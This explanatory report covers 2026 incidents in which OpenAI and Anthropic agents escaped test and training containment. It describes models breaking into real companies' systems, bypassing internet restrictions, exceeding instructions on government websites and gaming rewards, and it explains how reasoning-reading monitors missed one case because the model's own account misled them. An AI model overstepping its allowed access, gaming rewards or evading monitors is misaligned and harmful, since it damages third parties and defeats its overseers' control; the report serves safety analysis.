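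The agents also had fewer safeguards than the models customers use, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. So practice was more dangerous than serving, even though it involved no users.

OpenAI says the monitors it now uses, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But its investigators had improved their monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

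OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

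### Anthropic finds its own cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

In the tests, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

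In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and then used login details from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

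The two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents, the earliest of which was in April. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The first search also overlooked a set of transcripts in which Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, when it examined them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The new search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that it worked, but it was partly a self-check because Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models.

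Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it found that the models had tended to explain away evidence against this and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

Part of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. The internal model continued the attack in most of its reruns, although its original decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July report.

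In a simulated version of its case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Accepting the model's own description of the situation made these monitors less independent. OpenAI's new monitoring also relies on written reasoning, so it could have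 the same weakness.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, with software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

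Anthropic has also asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to conclude that the real internet is a simulation.

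### A training run that didn't stop

OpenAI's next reported failure happened during practice. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When that didn't work, it got past the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The article mentions no harm to anyone.

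OpenAI had argued in advance that the run was safe because the model couldn't reach the live internet and because monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent reached the internet, and monitoring raised an alert. The run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it ought to have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was one of the most severe alerts, the delay was five times the limit OpenAI had announced in August.

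The reward signal in training had correctly penalised the behaviour, but a penalty only makes an action less likely in later attempts. The agent had already sent its questions by the time the penalty took effect.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It also paused training, testing and tool use for its other most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

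Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing another set of incidents. During the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, though they apparently revealed no private information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

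### Why containment needs its own controls

A release gate controls only which version users get, so it could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That would have required containment, which limits what a model can reach and do while it practises or takes a test.

Testing a model before release can increase the danger. Developers run cybersecurity tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and they switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, another 10,000 runs with the same faulty set-up would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of causing another incident. A developer who responds to a failure like the GPT-4o update by testing more thoroughly therefore also needs to contain those tests.

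People disagree about how far better isolation would solve the problem. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July attack, and the agents still got out. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

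Some tests also need a live connection. Anthropic notes that in August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the model was deliberately given internet access. Isolation couldn't have prevented them, so the remaining protection was the model's own restraint and any means of stopping it in time.

It also matters whether a system stops when a control is missing or fails. Schröder's Lua system doesn't run the agent's commands if the machine lacks the required protection, but OpenAI's September run continued after its automatic stop had failed.

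### How often the separation works

Incident reports can't show how often developers stop a faulty update before it reaches anyone, because developers have little reason to announce these successes. Anthropic mentions one in its August post. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards and address notes to an imaginary reviewer. It then resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned to do this.

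A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs could have failed. Six break-ins among 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's wider search found seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The larger collection included a great deal of work that had nothing to do with breaking into computers, so the roughly 3,000-fold difference doesn't mean the models had become that much safer. Both figures omit undetected incidents, which victims can't be relied on to report.

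Outside reviews have limits too. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. The reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers, but they stand by their conclusions. The review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, according to a summary of it, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

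METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require researchers to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred during training, according to The Decoder.
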